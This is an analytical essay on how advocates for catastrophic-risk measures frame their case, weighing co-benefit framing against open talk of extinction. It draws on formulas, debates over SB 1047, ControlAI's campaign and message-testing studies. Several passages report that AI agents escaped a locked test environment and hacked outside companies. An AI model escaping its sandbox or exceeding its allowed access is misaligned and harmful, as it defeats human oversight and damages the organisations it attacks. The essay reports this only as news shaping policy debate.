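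Another commenter on Lewis's essay would avoid the compromise altogether, citing the Tinbergen rule of economic policy, under which a government needs at least as many instruments as it has targets. On this view, an aid budget should go to whatever reduces poverty most, even if that is gas power stations, while a separate climate budget pays for the cheapest cuts in emissions, such as conserving rainforest. This is sensible advice for a government that has both budgets, but advocates who fear catastrophes usually turn to co-benefits because they can't get a budget of their own.

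### Choosing directly when tail value is hard to estimate

The model assumes that somebody could identify the best design for a catastrophe, but in practice analysts have to estimate tail value and may estimate it badly. Lewis accepts that an indirect measure is sometimes the better guide, and says the choice depends on which measure correlates more closely with the truth. If q is the correlation between the analysts' estimates and real tail value, choosing by their estimates gives an expected tail score of q × m, compared with r × m for choosing by everyday benefit. With q at 0.3 and r at 0.5, choosing by everyday benefit gives an expected score of 0.93, and choosing by the analysts' estimates gives 0.56.

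Lewis's critic in the forum debate reasoned this way, arguing that work aimed at the distant future is so speculative that a strong record on ordinary measures should also raise our opinion of a programme's long-term value. Good evidence and quick feedback also help people notice when something isn't working. Lewis's answer in the essay is that people who defend a favourite cause this way tend to stop after saying that direct work is speculative. They seldom show that the link from their own cause to the long-term future is any less speculative, or that their cause is a better proxy than the alternatives.

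For resilience measures, q may be higher than the critic suggests. Nobody knows how likely an engineered pandemic is, but an engineer can measure how many particles a filter removes, and a hospital can switch off its network for a day to see what stops working. Such tests can't predict which catastrophe will happen, but they help designers rank designs against a given threat, which is most of what they need.

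Lewis also proposes a way to spot rationalisation. If animal charities were valuable mainly for their effect on the far future, he says, their supporters should favour the ones that affect it most. He finds it suspicious that they usually recommend the same ones as before. An advocate of classroom filters could apply this test by asking whether the specification changed once they began to worry about engineered pathogens. If the flow rate, the maintenance contract and the choice of buildings all stayed the same, the new worry probably didn't influence the design.

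### How a programme drifts after it gets its money

Even a well-designed programme can deteriorate through what sociologists call goal displacement. The term comes from Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, which describes officials who come to treat their rules as ends in themselves. Later researchers have also applied it to organisations that gradually replace a difficult purpose with an easier one. This can happen to shared programmes in at least three ways, none of which requires anyone to oppose the original purpose.

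Managers answer for what happens each year. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, a manager who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. In that time, the director of an outbreak detection network will have to account for five influenza seasons. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, show mathematically that when an employer can measure only some of a person's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Their remedies include weaker rewards and giving the hard-to-measure task to someone else. For the detection network, this might mean a small team responsible only for detecting unfamiliar pathogens.

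People who receive the money also try to influence how it is spent. A hospital that gets a cyber defence grant has old computers to replace, and its managers will ask the funder to let the grant cover them. The people who would die in a future catastrophe are not there to argue for spending on prevention. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency, won local support by running its farm programme through agricultural colleges that were close to established farming interests. These new partners gained influence over the agency's policies, including a retreat from keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. The case is uncomfortable for coalition-builders because the partnerships that helped the agency survive also made it lose some of its purpose.

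Hiring can have a slower effect. A programme that promises fewer sick days will recruit people who know about school attendance and building maintenance. They may do excellent work without learning that some of the funders were worried about an engineered virus, and after a few years they will be writing the specifications. Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared two Bolivian microfinance organisations that grew out of non-profits and had to combine banking with help for the poor. One hired people with experience in either banking or social work, and the two groups came into conflict. The other hired mostly inexperienced graduates, trained them in its own methods and stayed more stable. Recruitment can therefore help an organisation keep two purposes, but only if it tells recruits about both.

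Mission drift isn't inevitable. Critics of microfinance have long feared that lenders would abandon poor customers for richer ones, who take larger loans, but Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, found no rise in average loan size across the industry. That offers some reassurance, though a lender can check its average loan size at any time, and poor customers apply every week. A programme meant for a catastrophe may go decades without a comparable sign of drift.

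The size of a budget is a poor guide to how much of it addresses the worst risks. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a report for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Lewis writes that relevant spending already runs to billions of dollars a year but is "not perfectly allocated". Lewis's rough adjustment for quality leaves about $1 billion. This figure is a guess, and it isn't evidence of mission drift, since governments may never have intended the rest of the money for catastrophes. Spending records would be needed to show what happened to money that advocates did seek for catastrophes.

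Some measures are less prone to mission drift because they are hard to repurpose. A health department can reassign a team of analysts in an afternoon, but a school can't easily turn an ultraviolet lamp into something else, though the school can still neglect the lamp.

### The coalition's reply

Defenders of shared programmes can accept all this and still come out ahead, because a flawed programme that exists protects more people than a perfect one that nobody funds. Call a measure designed only for the catastrophe a pure measure. If advocates have to choose one campaign, the shared programme is the better choice when:

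share kept > (chance of adopting the pure measure × its tail value) ÷ (chance of adopting the shared programme × its planned tail value)

Suppose the pure measure has a 5% chance of adoption and a tail value of 100, in arbitrary units, and the shared programme has a 40% chance of adoption and a planned tail value of 30. The expected tail value is then 5 for the pure measure and 12 for the shared programme before any drift. To match the pure measure, the shared programme must keep 5/12, or about 42%, of its planned tail value. If it keeps only 40%, its expected tail value is 4.8, slightly less than the pure measure's.

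Whether advocates should choose a shared programme over a pure measure can depend on how fast the programme drifts. Suppose it loses a tenth of its remaining tail value each year, and the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the first 20 years. On average, the programme then keeps about 44% of its tail value when the catastrophe comes, which is just enough to justify choosing it. If it loses 15% a year, it keeps 32%, and the advocates should have asked for the pure measure.

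However, the formula assumes that the pure measure never drifts, which makes that measure look better than it is. A stockpile or detection team that goes unused in ordinary years has few defenders when a finance ministry is looking for savings. If the pure measure kept only half its tail value, the break-even share for the shared programme would fall to 21%.

The planned tail value of 30 may also be wrong. If the official chooses the design on everyday benefit alone, and the selection model's 8.6-fold loss applies, a shared programme is worth about 12 when a pure measure is worth 100. With a 40% chance of adoption, the shared campaign is then worth only 4.7, less than the pure campaign even without drift. If the official weighs everyday benefit and tail value equally, the shared programme is worth about 56 and needs to keep only 22% of that to match the pure campaign, assuming the official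 is just as likely to adopt it. Advocates who use co-benefit framing therefore have a strong reason to stay involved after they win the vote, when somebody writes the specification.

So far the advocates have had only one campaign, and choosing the shared programme has left the pure measure with no chance. In reality it may keep some. Let c be the chance that the pure measure is adopted even though the advocates campaigned for the shared one. If the two measures' tail values simply add up, the break-even share in the example becomes:

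(5% − c) × 100 ÷ 12

If c is 2%, the break-even share falls from 42% to 25%. If c is 5%, the shared campaign has not set back the pure measure, and any tail value it keeps is a gain. Above 5%, the shared programme is worth having even if drift removes all its own tail value. The value of c could be that high if the programme trained the engineers and built the factories that a pure measure would need. But it could also be close to zero if a minister who has just paid for "pandemic-ready" schools regards the problem as solved.

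## The case for stating the catastrophic concern openly

If advocates for air filters in schools talk only about sick days, a minister may think "pandemic-ready" schools have solved the problem without ever hearing how bad a pandemic could get. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that advocates should name what they think is the real problem. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligent AI. His advice is for anyone who shares his fear of that danger, and perhaps especially for people who work on AI policy.

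### What counts as candour

Soares thinks many of these people talk about a different danger from the one they fear. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

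He gives examples of candid and evasive statements. It is candid to say that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and that humanity shouldn't be running it, or to tell a listener that AI is their most likely cause of death. It is evasive to say that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons, or that AI companies should manage "tail risks", if the speaker believes the danger is much larger. Someone whose main fear is an engineered pathogen could honestly say the sentence about bioweapons.

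The advice to state the catastrophic concern openly is less helpful to advocates who think a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who accepts Toby Ord's 3% estimate for a catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century has to say that the chance is small and the stakes are enormous. A commenter on Soares's post warned that people hear such claims all the time and have learned to ignore them. Soares agrees that the small-chance argument does damage, but he recommends saying that the danger is large, which advocates can honestly do only if they believe it.

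Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. An advocate can politely tell a senator what she believes, offer to explain why, and add that they can meanwhile "work together in areas where our interests overlap". Soares accepts that people can support the same measure for different reasons. He objects when one of them hides the reason, and his objection here is practical, separate from any question of honesty.

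Soares thinks it is often no easier to persuade people of the substitute concern than the real one, and that time spent on the substitute is lost. Arguing for it can also alienate people who would have agreed about extinction but dislike the smaller proposal. Listeners notice when a proposal doesn't fit its stated reason, and Soares asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would request annual reports.

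Air filters are less open to this suspicion, because fewer sick days are reason enough to buy an ordinary filter. But if the advocate insists on a higher flow rate than attendance alone can justify, a board member will ask what the extra capacity is for. The advocate then has to mention pandemic risk or settle for the weaker model.

### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Soares says it would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Friends of his helped draft it, and he advised making it much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules strong enough to prevent it. One of the drafters took the veto as proof that this advice was dead wrong. The drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been a little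 weaker.

Soares drew the opposite lesson, based on what national politicians were saying about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said it would put the United States behind China. J.D. Vance said it would entrench existing technology companies and shut out new ones. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and that its modest reporting requirements had hidden the danger that worried its authors.

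He concedes that the episode doesn't show which view is right, since each side found support in it for what it already thought. Both views are compatible with the failure of the bill California considered. They differ on how a milder or a blunter bill would have fared, and nobody introduced either. The result also depended on one governor's decision, so chance could have played a large part.

The two may not have disagreed about the bill's prospects. In the comments, Soares recalls telling the drafters that a blunt bill would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate, though he admits this could be hindsight. A critical commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. The commenter also thought SB 1047 as written would have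 reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares replied that a mild bill is itself harmful, because it implies that annual safety reports could more or less deal with the problem and that serious people don't talk about extinction.

Later laws give the drafter some support by showing that modest bills could pass. By June 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California had enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, both mainly about transparency. But AI had advanced a long way since the veto, and the success of mild bills is little evidence of how a blunt one would have fared.

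Timing also complicates the dispute. The drafter later admitted that the praise for Soares's book was "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington would accept, but added that even if candour worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Another commenter, whose team wrote a report mostly in 2023, remembered fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By 2025, this commenter thought honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted.

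### Endorsements and private dinners

Soares's main public evidence is the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even if the seven had been a random sample of the profession, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would praise the book would run from about 29% to 96%.

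The people who commented for Soares weren't a random sample, and he is fairly open about how they were selected. Famous people he emailed cold mostly didn't answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. He did much better with people he could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke. He tried to keep a table of every approach, but it "quickly devolved into chaos". The site's curator, who chose to feature the post, found the argument only moderately convincing because of this selection and asked for proper research on which rhetoric works with which audience.

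Someone involved with the book answered that the endorsements would be surprising even if the team had picked only the best. That is a fair defence of the narrower claim that respected people will publicly take extinction seriously, which some advocates had doubted. But a handful of endorsements can't show how a typical legislator reacts, and endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than casting a vote.

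The dinners are even weaker evidence, because Soares can't share the details and officials who come to dinner to discuss AI are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. He also reports that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. That makes their agreement less useful to an advocate, because a bill needs people who will defend it in front of voters.

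A PauseAI organiser once believed that people who joined over other issues would come to care about extinction risk, as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI then got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but received no response, and its media campaigns on copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does. This is one organisation's experience of campaigning on immediate harms, not of co-benefit framing, but it undercuts the assumption that it is always easier to recruit people over such harms than over extinction.

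Other commenters agreed that advocates should be candid but disputed what a candid person would say. One, who puts the risk at around 25%, said they couldn't honestly tell officials that AI development "should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. Another pointed out that climate activists can demand deep cuts in emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. On that view, a small request needn't look suspicious if the advocate has also made the large one.

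### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried something close to Soares's advice with a larger group. It says that since November 2024 it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office about the risk of extinction. Its site lists over 100 supporters, including a former AI minister, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 125 by July 2026. If most of them signed after a briefing, that is a high rate of agreement, though lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation.

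ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than what its signatories heard. It begins by noting that Nobel prizewinners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It adds that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it has promised. Signatories can therefore acknowledge that other people fear extinction without saying they fear it themselves, and they don't have to support a ban. ControlAI's Canadian statement, by contrast, calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

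The British campaign went further in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the bill would ban AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding human authorities, restrict the precursors of such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and that the government answered that it was not the right approach.

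ControlAI also worked with Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which PauseAI UK hopes to amend too. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Over 10 MPs support it. Sobel made the case to a newspaper by citing coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and people who have never thought about superintelligence can also accept that reason.

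Fewer lawmakers have supported the more specific requests. Over 125 supported the statement, over 70 the ban and over 10 the amendment. The comparison is rough because the statement's total includes members of devolved legislatures, while the amendment's includes only MPs. ControlAI does not claim to have changed the law so far.

### Open calls for slower development in 2026

Speaking openly about catastrophic AI risk became much easier in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that on 21 July OpenAI revealed its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around" new capabilities. He based his case for resilience on the danger itself and did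 not appeal to everyday benefits.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and SmarterX, an AI education company, later put the number above 1,300. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The one-sentence request does not mention catastrophe, and it asks for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. In its statement of support, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

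Amodei went further in a September essay, arguing that companies should pace advances in capability so that safety research can catch up. Altman backed him, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) observes that it is now hard to dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. Officials who fear ridicule for raising the concern can therefore quote the people who build the systems.

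It is less clear that candid advocates caused this. The critic who doubted Soares on SB 1047 had argued that opinion in Washington was shifting almost entirely because AI was improving. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates were responsible for much of the shift. The events of July fit the critic's explanation better because the letter came so soon after the break-in, though its organisers may have started before the break-in.

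Being blunt enough to call AI developers evil might have made the letter harder to organise. In the 2025 comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged people to do this, reasoning that nobody would believe warnings of extinction from people who stayed friendly with those responsible. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that such attacks, which by then included a comparison with Eichmann, gave him no desire to talk to the people making them. A year later, much of the letter's authority came from the signatures of employees like him.

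### From statements to law

So far, open concern has produced more statements and bills than laws. President Donald Trump responded in September by posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, probably the bluntest bill Congress has seen on the subject. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause the development of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that the House and Senate versions were still in committee in November.

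The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so the result can't separate fear of superintelligence from anger about electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That bill, which addressed an everyday grievance, had a large bipartisan majority, while the superintelligence ban was still in committee.

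A strong AI bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

Britain's government has moved further, at least in what it says. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could advance faster than people can control it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he will also chair a new Cabinet committee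 on AI, and that his proposed safeguards include human control, incident reporting and independent assessment of companies. The committee and the G20 agenda commit a prime minister's time, but they don't yet bind any company. Burnham's warning came days after a cyberattack on a government department that he said AI tools had enabled, so ControlAI's briefings are only one possible influence on him.

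In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks winning over enough Republicans to override a veto might mean weakening an AI bill until it was not especially useful. SB 1047's drafters faced a similar choice. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, tightening chip export controls, protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports to Congress.

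## Whether everyday framing wins more support

Much of the dispute over candour rests on what advocates remember of their meetings with politicians. A few researchers have instead tested competing messages about AI on large numbers of ordinary people. Extinction came last in both tests that ranked it against other harms from AI. But these researchers compared reasons to act against AI, and none asked whether people would pay for air filters or hospital backups. The closest evidence on that question comes from climate policy, and it is mixed.

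### An American test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. For each question, they chose the most and the least compelling message as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

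Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least from message to message. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they were worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about existential risk, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worrying security news raised the scores. An engineered pandemic is arguably closer to weapons of mass destruction than to an AI takeover, so people who fear such a pandemic may be able to say so without invoking existential risk, the least popular message.

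A simple way to score such a test is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores always average zero. A message's score therefore shows how it compares with the others, not whether it would get people to visit their representative's office. A campaigner can use the scores to choose a message from the list, but not to estimate how many people it would move. Respondents also didn't have to act on any of the messages.

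Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total, so chance probably explains little of the ranking. A bigger weakness is that only three messages represent each theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did badly enough to pull down the whole theme's average. The other two averaged zero. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that the field needs tests of many more messages.

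They offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. But they admit they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI, so the ranking is better supported than the explanation.

The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They worry about catastrophic risk themselves and had no obvious motive to make the extinction framing perform worse. However, the foundation's own survey had suggested jobs and children as campaign themes before they ran the test.

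### Why jobs did worse in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, also wanted to know what turns concern into action. On Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, it proposed to find messages that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. In March 2026, it published the results of a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults.

The lab tested 11 arguments and describes the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last. Anger, not fear, was the emotion most strongly associated with action.

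The technology founder who argued against leading with extinction also gives scores from the lab's index, which appear here beside the American ranking.

| Harm from AI | American ranking | British index |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | No message on this | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Harm to children | Second of six | No argument on this |
| Harm to relationships | No separate theme | 38 |
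| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the other arguments against the strongest one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the jobs message did better than the extinction message in both. Jobs may have come first in the American test only because that test had no environmental message. The countries also differ, and Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made job losses feel more immediate to Americans.

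Their focus groups suggest another explanation. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way might well pick the jobs message from a list of four and still do nothing. It is also hard to be angry at anyone over a problem you see as your own responsibility, which would fit the lab's finding about anger.

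A data centre, unlike superintelligence, gives people a local decision to oppose, because it needs a planning application, a water permit and approval from officials. The lab cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant there.

The harm that worries people most may therefore not be the one they act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter about opposition to AI, reports that AI-enabled warfare was the greatest concern in the lab's research, and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to prompt protest. The trial gives a reason to doubt that inference, because the harm people mention first was much less effective than the environment at moving them to act.

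More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. A signature is better evidence of support than a stated intention, though signing takes little effort. The overall figure doesn't show which arguments persuaded people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. If each person read only one argument, each argument had about 315 readers, and the difference in signing rates between any two arguments would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Only large differences would be detectable.

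The founder also compares PauseAI UK's joint march in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference in support, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

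*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes, as some critics say. If they did, advocates who speak openly about extinction would be hurting potential allies. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, read about AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of present harms or as a benefit, and then reported their concerns. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

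In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". An advocate can therefore talk about extinction without making the public care less about biased hiring software or children's safety. The experiments measured worry, not willingness to act, so they don't show that she will win the public's support.

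It is also easier to worry about several risks at once than to divide money or an official's time among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

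The philosophical study *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported at this level too, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside talk of extinction. This is reassuring but not decisive, since that attention might have grown faster without such talk.

### How many people fear losing control of AI

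Trippenbach and colleagues write that the share of people worried about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, citing a British government survey from 2023 and the Seismic Foundation's survey from 2025. The technology founder, however, writes that Seismic found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

In Seismic's survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. If 60% also fear losing control of AI, many people are already worried, and advocates need to persuade them to act. If the true figure is 36%, advocates have to rebuild the concern first.

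Both accounts cite Seismic, but they can hardly be describing the same question. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A two-year trend would need a starting figure from an earlier poll, and a change in the wording or the countries could account for much of the fall. For example, 60% of people might say they are concerned when asked only about loss of control, while 36% might choose it from a list of dangers. That is a guess, and only a comparison of the original questions could confirm it. Until someone makes one, neither figure is good evidence of a trend.

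The evidence is stronger that people want action on AI but rank it below other problems. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based partly on a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes the public's views on AI as strong and "largely protective". But when Seismic asked people to rank society's problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Campaigns could therefore achieve more by making AI a higher priority for the public than by winning over a few more supporters of regulation.

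### Changing the reason for the same climate policy

Climate researchers have come closer to testing co-benefit framing itself, because cutting emissions can also create jobs and improve health.

*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) reports a survey of 6,196 people in 24 countries about what else they thought would happen if society dealt with climate change. Those who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. These beliefs predicted action about as well as the belief that climate change is important, even among people who weren't convinced that it is real. This finding is consistent with the case for incompletely theorized agreement.

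Bernauer and McGrath (2016) reported a less encouraging result in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with 1,675 people in total, some participants read a justification for climate policy based on the risks of climate change, while others read one based on innovation and green jobs, stronger communities or better health. The alternative justifications did little to increase support, and Bernauer and McGrath recommended keeping climate risk as the main justification.

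The two findings are compatible. Bain and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held, and someone who favours climate action for another reason may come to expect good things from it. Even if the beliefs lead to action, a short passage of text may not be enough to change them. Bernauer and McGrath's result is better evidence about framing because they kept the policy the same and changed the reason for it, as an advocate would.

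The weak effect of reframing climate policy may still not carry over to filters. Most people had opinions about climate change long before they joined an experiment, while a school board may never have discussed ventilation and could be easier to influence. The samples were also small enough to miss an effect of a few percentage points, which could decide a close vote. On the other hand, Bain and colleagues found that progress and community were the co-benefits that stood out. Filters mainly offer better health, which was one of the reasons that did little to raise support in Bernauer and McGrath's study.

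If everyday reasons add no support, an advocate may lose none by naming the danger she fears. But climate risk was already a familiar reason for climate policy, so its success doesn't show that citing engineered pathogens would win as much support for buying filters.

### From a child's safety to rules for frontier models

Winning support for action on a proximate harm is only the first step towards rules on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Once these measures exist, governments could use them against larger dangers.

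They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security grew into a lasting environmental agenda, though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction. They also warn that a campaign might stop at parental controls, or that the industry might dismiss the issue as a moral panic.

As a rough calculation, suppose the British index is proportional to the number of people each argument mobilises, although nobody has shown this. A jobs campaign would then produce 58 units of pressure for every 14 from an extinction campaign. If all the extinction campaign's pressure goes towards rules on catastrophic risk, the jobs campaign produces more pressure for those rules only if more than 14/58 of its own, or about 24%, goes towards them. For an environmental campaign, the threshold is 14%.

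None of the studies measured this share, and it probably differs from one harm to another. Environmental campaigners mostly ask for limits on water use, electricity and building. A ban on new data centres could slow AI by restricting computing power, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and climate activists fought a huge data centre that Meta wanted to build. Meta dropped the plan in July 2022. The dispute later led to a national rule, but it only confined the largest data centres to two sites.

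The founder's main precedent, the UK's Online Safety Act, is more promising because the law has kept growing. Early in 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people, including children, the British government said it would make sure the Act covered AI chatbots. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the government also planned to make platforms remove abusive content within 48 hours of identifying it. The Act has also survived a repeal petition signed by over half a million people, as Parliament debated repeal and rejected it.

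The history of the Act fits the founder's account less well. Molly Russell died in November 2017, and her father's campaign drew national attention in January 2019. But ministers had promised in May 2018 to legislate on the full range of online harms, legal and illegal. The campaign probably gave the law urgency and helped to sustain support for it until it passed in October 2023. The campaign is weaker evidence that concern about one harm broadened a narrow law, because the government had already planned a broad one.

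The additions have also stayed close to the Act's original subject, what people see and share online. The Act has not led to a duty to check, before a model is released, whether it could help someone make a weapon. The government's 2026 rejection of a ban on superintelligence also suggests that laws to protect children don't automatically make ministers willing to restrain the most capable systems.

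California's experience suggests that rules on frontier models may not need everyday framing to pass. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025, about two weeks before he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Concern about children may still have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general.

### Tests still to run

All three AI studies predate July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies. The disclosure may have changed how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues thought such warnings failed partly because nobody had experienced anything like an AI escaping control, but people have now at least read about something similar.

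*Pull the plug*, a news report republished by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, says that after the break-in, volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. These are the group's own figures and the numbers are small, but the jump suggests that talk of extinction can mobilise some people.

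Events may matter more than wording. In data collected by Trippenbach and colleagues, search interest in AI regulation stayed near zero through several open letters and summits, and rose only in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide. A new message test would have to separate the effect of the message from the effect of that week's news.

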